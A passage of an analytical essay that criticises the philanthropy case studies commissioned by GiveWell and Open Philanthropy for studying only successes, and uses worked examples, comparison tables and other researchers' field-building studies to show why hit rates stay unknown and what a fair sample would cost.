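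| Urban Institute | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Muehlhauser's fields | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 15 |

Two of the cases, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, are failures. Two others, Brown's study of four American student movements and Walsh's review of conservative giving to universities, have no single outcome. Neoliberalism, animal advocacy, HIV drugs, nuclear nonproliferation and the Pugwash conferences are the five cases that are not mainly American, though Americans played a large part in all of them.

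Of the 18 cases with a clear outcome, ten are mainly about events since 1980. Only neoliberalism and animal advocacy began before the Second World War, and Muehlhauser was mostly interested in what happened to them afterwards. This is odd, because nine of the 14 cases that most impressed Karnofsky in 2012 were from before 1950. He had also found the most impressive achievements in research, particularly medical research, and in health care. The historians studied none of the early cases and no medical research, so they didn't cover philanthropy's greatest successes. They mostly studied recent American policy work.

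There was good reason to prefer recent cases, since a method that worked in 1910 may not work today. Karnofsky noticed that early foundations could commission a panel of experts on, say, medical education and get instant attention for its report, whereas many foundations now publish such reports and struggle to get anyone to read them. But studying recent successes doesn't show how many recent projects failed.

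### The missing list of failures

Hassenfeld's plan, which Open Philanthropy republished as *GiveWell’s History of Philanthropy/Philanthropy Journalism Project*, called for a list of 20 major failures that could have provided some balance. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy do not appear to have produced the list, and Coefficient Giving now describes the historians' task as analysing "major philanthropic success stories".

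The list would have been hard to compile, partly because the verdict on a project can change. One person at the 2013 meeting said that after campaign finance reform was defeated in 1993, foundations spent heavily on a narrower goal and helped to pass the McCain-Feingold Act of 2002. Many of them then thought the job was done and left. Nobody remained to oppose a lawyer in Indiana who brought a series of cases that ended in *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that allowed companies and unions to spend freely on elections. A historian could reasonably have called the work a success in 2003 and a failure in 2011. Someone else pointed out that the campaign for same-sex marriage might have looked like a failure at the wrong moment.

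### What Karnofsky admitted

In 2012 Karnofsky wrote of the Casebook that "its usefulness is severely limited by the lack of 'failure stories'" and by the lack of dissenting views. He wanted to know how many failures accompanied the successes in each sector and at each foundation. He didn't blame the compilers, because foundations published so little of substance about their results.

In a November 2013 post, he asked how often philanthropists succeed in changing policy. He consulted the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Steven Teles and the policy writer Mark Schmitt, and concluded that nobody had looked systematically at a large number of attempts. He thought a good answer could take "an enormous, long-term effort", and suggested that GiveWell might one day catalogue the policy work of "a representative set of foundations". Such a catalogue would have largely solved the problem,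 but GiveWell and Open Philanthropy do not seem to have made one.

By 2018 Karnofsky was calling the case studies "cherry-picked". He defended the choice to study successes on the ground that "there's a lot more ways to fail than there are ways to succeed". This is a sensible reason for someone who wants to learn how to carry out a project, but someone deciding whether the project is worth trying needs to know how often similar attempts have failed. In the same interview Karnofsky named science, policy and advocacy as things in which philanthropy "really had a track record of doing well". The cases he had read could not establish a track record, because they were chosen for their success and a track record includes failures.

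### Ten successes out of a hundred attempts

Choosing cases because they succeeded, which researchers call selection on the outcome, can make a useless method look essential. Suppose funders make 100 attempts to build new fields. In 80 they use the standard methods, such as workshops, fellowships and research centres, and eight succeed. In the other 20 they do something else, and two succeed. Both approaches succeed 10% of the time, but a study of only the successes would find the standard methods in eight cases out of ten.

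In a hypothetical set of 100 attempts to build a field, 80 use the standard methods and 10 succeed, including 8 of those 80. A historian who studies only the successes will find that 80% of them used the standard methods, and may well conclude that the methods help. But they made no difference, because the success rate was 10% with them (8 of 80) and 10% without them (2 of 20). The historian could have discovered this by looking at the 90 failures, 72 of which (also 80%) used the standard methods.

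The same ten successes are compatible with very different truths, depending on how many attempts of each kind there were.

| Attempts with standard methods | Successes | Success rate | Attempts without them | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 16% | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| 80 | 8 | 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 95 | 8 | 8% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The historian sees the same ten cases in every row, although the standard methods quadruple the chance of success in the first row and reduce it in the last.

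Muehlhauser's main finding was that the obvious methods "often work". He called them obvious because most funders would think of them, so funders probably used them in most of the failed attempts too. His cases therefore can't be used to distinguish between the rows of the table. They do show that the obvious methods don't prevent success, which is a useful but much weaker finding.

The two failed fields don't help much. Muehlhauser decided how many to include, so six fields that grew and two that failed don't imply a 75% success rate. He also looked mainly at how the advocates of cryonics and nanotechnology treated other scientists, not at whether their funders had tried fellowships or research centres. He noted that philanthropists had largely sustained both fields, so they didn't fail for a complete lack of donors. The most informative cases would have been fields that had everything on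 his list and still disappeared.

### Is it enough that hits exist?

Karnofsky's defence was that a funder who practises hits-based giving doesn't need to know what usually happens. He said at an event in May 2017 that philanthropy's past successes were big enough to make the approach "at least plausible" (transcript in Open Philanthropy 2017).

The histories support the modest claim that foundations sometimes achieve something very large, as they did with the Green Revolution. But a funder needs to know whether the approach is likely to be worth the money, and that depends on how often it succeeds.

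A list of successful projects doesn't show whether a funding approach was a good one, because that also depends on how many projects were tried. Suppose each project costs $10 million and a hit produces benefits worth $1 billion, so the funder breaks even if one project in 100 is a hit. If a historian has found ten hits and funders made 500 attempts, the hit rate was 2% and each dollar bought two dollars of benefit. If they made 2,000 attempts, the hit rate was 0.5%, each dollar bought fifty cents of benefit, and they would have done better to spend the money on something safer.

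The break-even rate also rises if the funder deserves only part of the credit, as the commissioned historians usually found. If the funder deserves a quarter of the credit for a $1 billion hit, its share is $250 million, and the project has to succeed 4% of the time to break even. Famous hits also tend to be the largest ones, so a funder's next hit will probably be smaller than the best-known examples.

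The argument gets stronger as hits get larger. If a hit were worth $100 billion, a funder would break even with one success in 10,000 projects. But a funder who made 500 grants at those odds would have only about a 5% chance of seeing even one hit, so the approach would almost certainly look like a waste of money even though it was right on average.

Karnofsky's 2013 post contains a real example to test. From 1991 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation spent about $700 million on reducing tobacco use in the United States. It paid for research, young researchers, a national campaign group and indirect support for lobbying in the states. An evaluation credited it with between 5.3 million and 14.2 million fewer smokers. Karnofsky used 10 million as a round figure, or $70 per person. At the time, GiveWell estimated that its top charity could add a year of life for about $80, so the campaign looked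 very competitive if quitting smoking adds several years to a life. He stressed that he had not checked the figures.

The calculation counts only the campaign that worked. If foundations had paid for nine others of the same size that achieved nothing, the ten together would have cost $7 billion, or $700 per person who quit smoking. Each person who quit would then have to gain almost nine years of life for the ten campaigns to match GiveWell's top charity. Lifelong smokers lose about ten years on average, and people who quit in middle age regain only some of those years. So a 90% failure rate, which Karnofsky often used as an illustration, is enough to turn an outstanding result into an ordinary one. This also assumes that the foundation deserves all the credit the evaluation gave it.

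### Was AI really like these fields?

Muehlhauser had a practical reason to look for cases that resembled AI risk. It seemed to be the youngest of Open Philanthropy's fields, and the one where staff were most likely to use the lessons soon. In mid-2016 the field was tiny and mainstream researchers mostly ignored it, and several of his cases began the same way. Those were reasonable features to match for the next two or three years of grants.

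Other features, including industry's money, may have mattered more in the long run. Bioethicists and geriatricians did not work next to companies that wanted to hire them and were spending billions on the thing they worried about. AI companies profit from some safety research, because customers prefer a system that does what they ask, but they may lose money from other parts of it, such as evidence that they should delay a product. Muehlhauser saw how much business money had helped neoliberalism and warned that the strategy might fail for ideas with no rich beneficiaries. He didn't discuss a field whose natural backers benefit from only some of its conclusions.

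The cases also differed from AI in speed. The Hartford Foundation worked on geriatrics for 30 years, and Teles advised funders to be ready to wait decades. In 2016 Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and ChatGPT came out about six years after Muehlhauser chose his cases. A funder can be patient with geriatrics because people age at a predictable rate. Patience is riskier in a field that has to be ready before a technology arrives, and none of the fields in the report faced a deadline like that.

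Drug development, aviation or computer security would have been closer matches to AI in terms of industry funding. Karnofsky asked for studies of such industries in 2023, about eight years after staff began choosing AI grants.

### Fields that other researchers chose

A few researchers have picked their cases differently, though none of them escaped the problem completely.

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment asked how academic fields that aim to develop a technology become self-sustaining, meaning that they can attract money and people without relying on a small group of funders. They studied ten fields, spending about 10 to 20 hours on most of them. For each field they recorded, year by year, which of 29 factors were present, such as early prototypes or a prestigious advocate. They judged that eight fields had become self-sustaining. *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*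 gives their best guess at the reasons.

| Field | Self-sustaining from | What made the difference, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion reactors | 1955 | A false report of success set off a race between governments |
| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | A workshop at Dartmouth College united the early researchers |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Researchers built the first fully solid lithium battery |
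| Quantum computing | 1996 | A new algorithm had implications for national security, and the US government offered money |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Government money led to two influential papers |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | One scientist worked on it for 20 years until the tools were good enough |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Two scientists found a way to avoid dangerous inflammation |
| Clean meat (grown from cells) | 2013 | The public saw a prototype burger |
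| Atomically precise manufacturing | Never | |
| Engineered negligible senescence (repairing the damage of ageing) | Never | |

This list consists mainly of governments and discoveries. A private donor appears in only one of the eight explanations, the one for clean meat, where Google co-founder Sergey Brin paid for the burger event. That explanation also gives a large role to Jason Matheny, later the founding director of Open Philanthropy's think tank at Georgetown. But summaries this short can leave out donors. For example, the summary for AI doesn't mention the Rockefeller Foundation, which helped pay for the Dartmouth workshop.

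The eight fields took between 5 and 63 years to become self-sustaining, with a median of 18. If AI safety research began in earnest around 2015, the median pace would make it self-sustaining in about 2033, near the end of Karnofsky's 20-year window. However, these fields were trying to build something and could win people over with a prototype, while AI safety mostly tries to prevent harm from things that other people build.

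Snodin and Kinniment found that prototypes, researcher networks and funders willing to accept failure tended to appear in the 20 years before a field became self-sustaining. This is weaker support for funding research and workshops than it seems. Snodin pointed out that a field can hardly be self-sustaining without funding and a few researchers who know each other, so two of these factors are almost part of the definition. The study also found that neither a prestigious advocate nor government interest seemed necessary.

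The failed fields differed from the others in only two obvious ways. They had no prototypes, and mainstream scientists had opposed them. This resembles Muehlhauser's explanation of cryonics and nanotechnology, but it is not independent evidence, because atomically precise manufacturing is another name for molecular nanotechnology and both studies therefore used the same failure. Snodin explained that failed fields were hard to find, and that the choice of these two probably reflected contact with effective altruists, rationalists and futurists. Such people may be especially drawn to ambitious ideas that scientists dislike. Muehlhauser belonged to the same circles. Any general lesson about hostile scientists depends on the two studies' three failed fields, all of which futurists admire.

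Animal Ethics' *Establishing a research field in natural sciences* (2020) compares three fields that the charity chose from a list of ten. Its researchers wanted fields that were recent, belonged to the life sciences and combined facts with moral judgements. They read the literature and interviewed eight experts. They found that the fields had grown to different extents:

- Conservation biology became a major discipline. Private conservation groups funded the scientists' efforts to create it and pressed for laws that gave them work.
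- Animal welfare science did well too, mainly because governments paid for it after the public became worried about factory farming.
- Cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds, had no comparable support from outside universities and is still small.

This is the closest any of these samples comes to testing whether outside support helps, and the result suggests that it does. But it covers only three fields, and the lack of support was partly the scientists' own doing. To avoid controversy, cognitive ethologists at first took no moral position, so animal charities probably did not see the field as relevant.

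Animal welfare science is also a counterexample to the lesson that Karnofsky drew from cryonics. Ruth Harrison's popular book on factory farming came out when few scientists were interested in the subject. The publicity helped to create the field, because it led to a British government inquiry, public money for research, and laws that required expert advice. The case also resembles AI safety in a way that most of Muehlhauser's cases don't, since the scientists were studying the harm done by a rich industry.

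Animal Ethics concluded that it was "difficult to draw clear generalizations", and that many of the actions that had worked were "relatively common sense". Muehlhauser had reached much the same view, but the agreement does not confirm it. All ten fields on the charity's list were already recognised fields, so its researchers could not have seen cases where common-sense actions failed to establish one. They did add that conferences and training programmes may not be feasible at the very start, when too few scholars are interested.

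Publication records provide a much larger sample. Learning Planet Institute's *Quantifying the rise and fall of research fields* (2022) describes a study that used 1.5 million articles to trace the history of 175 fields in physics, mathematics and computer science. The sample includes fields that peaked in the 1990s and have little activity today, as well as booming ones such as AI. It still leaves out ideas that never became recognised subjects. The records also don't show who funded the work, so a funder could use them to estimate rates of growth and decline but not the effect of a fellowship.

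Accounts of failure do exist. According to Coefficient Giving's *Exploring Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, by 2013 Karnofsky had read Skocpol's study of why the American climate bill failed. The 2016 edition of *Millions Saved*, a global health collection that Good Ventures helped to update, covers 18 successful programmes and four that fell short. Failures like these can show what went wrong, but a few selected cases, whether failures or successes, can't show how often such efforts fail.

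### What a fair sample would have cost

Karnofsky thought a proper answer would take an enormous effort, and if hits are rare he was probably right. Suppose a researcher picked 100 old grants at random and spent 20 hours on each, the upper end of what Snodin and Kinniment usually spent on a field. At $75 an hour, the rate Karnofsky offered for the studies of industry standards, this would cost $150,000, less than the $250,000 Hassenfeld had in mind for 2013. But the sample would have a 13% chance of containing no hits if the true hit rate were 2%, and a 61% chance if it were 0.5%, so it couldn't reliably distinguish a good strategy from a bad one. A sample of 500 would do much better, but would cost $750,000. At the same rate and hours per grant, the $1,500 Wildeford offered in 2016 for a study of the hit rate would have paid for research on one grant.

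The question about young fields is much cheaper to answer, because survival is more common than a billion-dollar hit. A researcher could pick 30 small subjects that held a workshop in 1975, without knowing what became of them, and find out which ones had professors and journals 20 years later. At the same rate this would cost $45,000, about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures spent on history grants. If 10% of such subjects survived, the researcher would expect to find three survivors, and if half did, 15. Staff would have learned more about how often the obvious methods work from either result than from another history of a well-known field.
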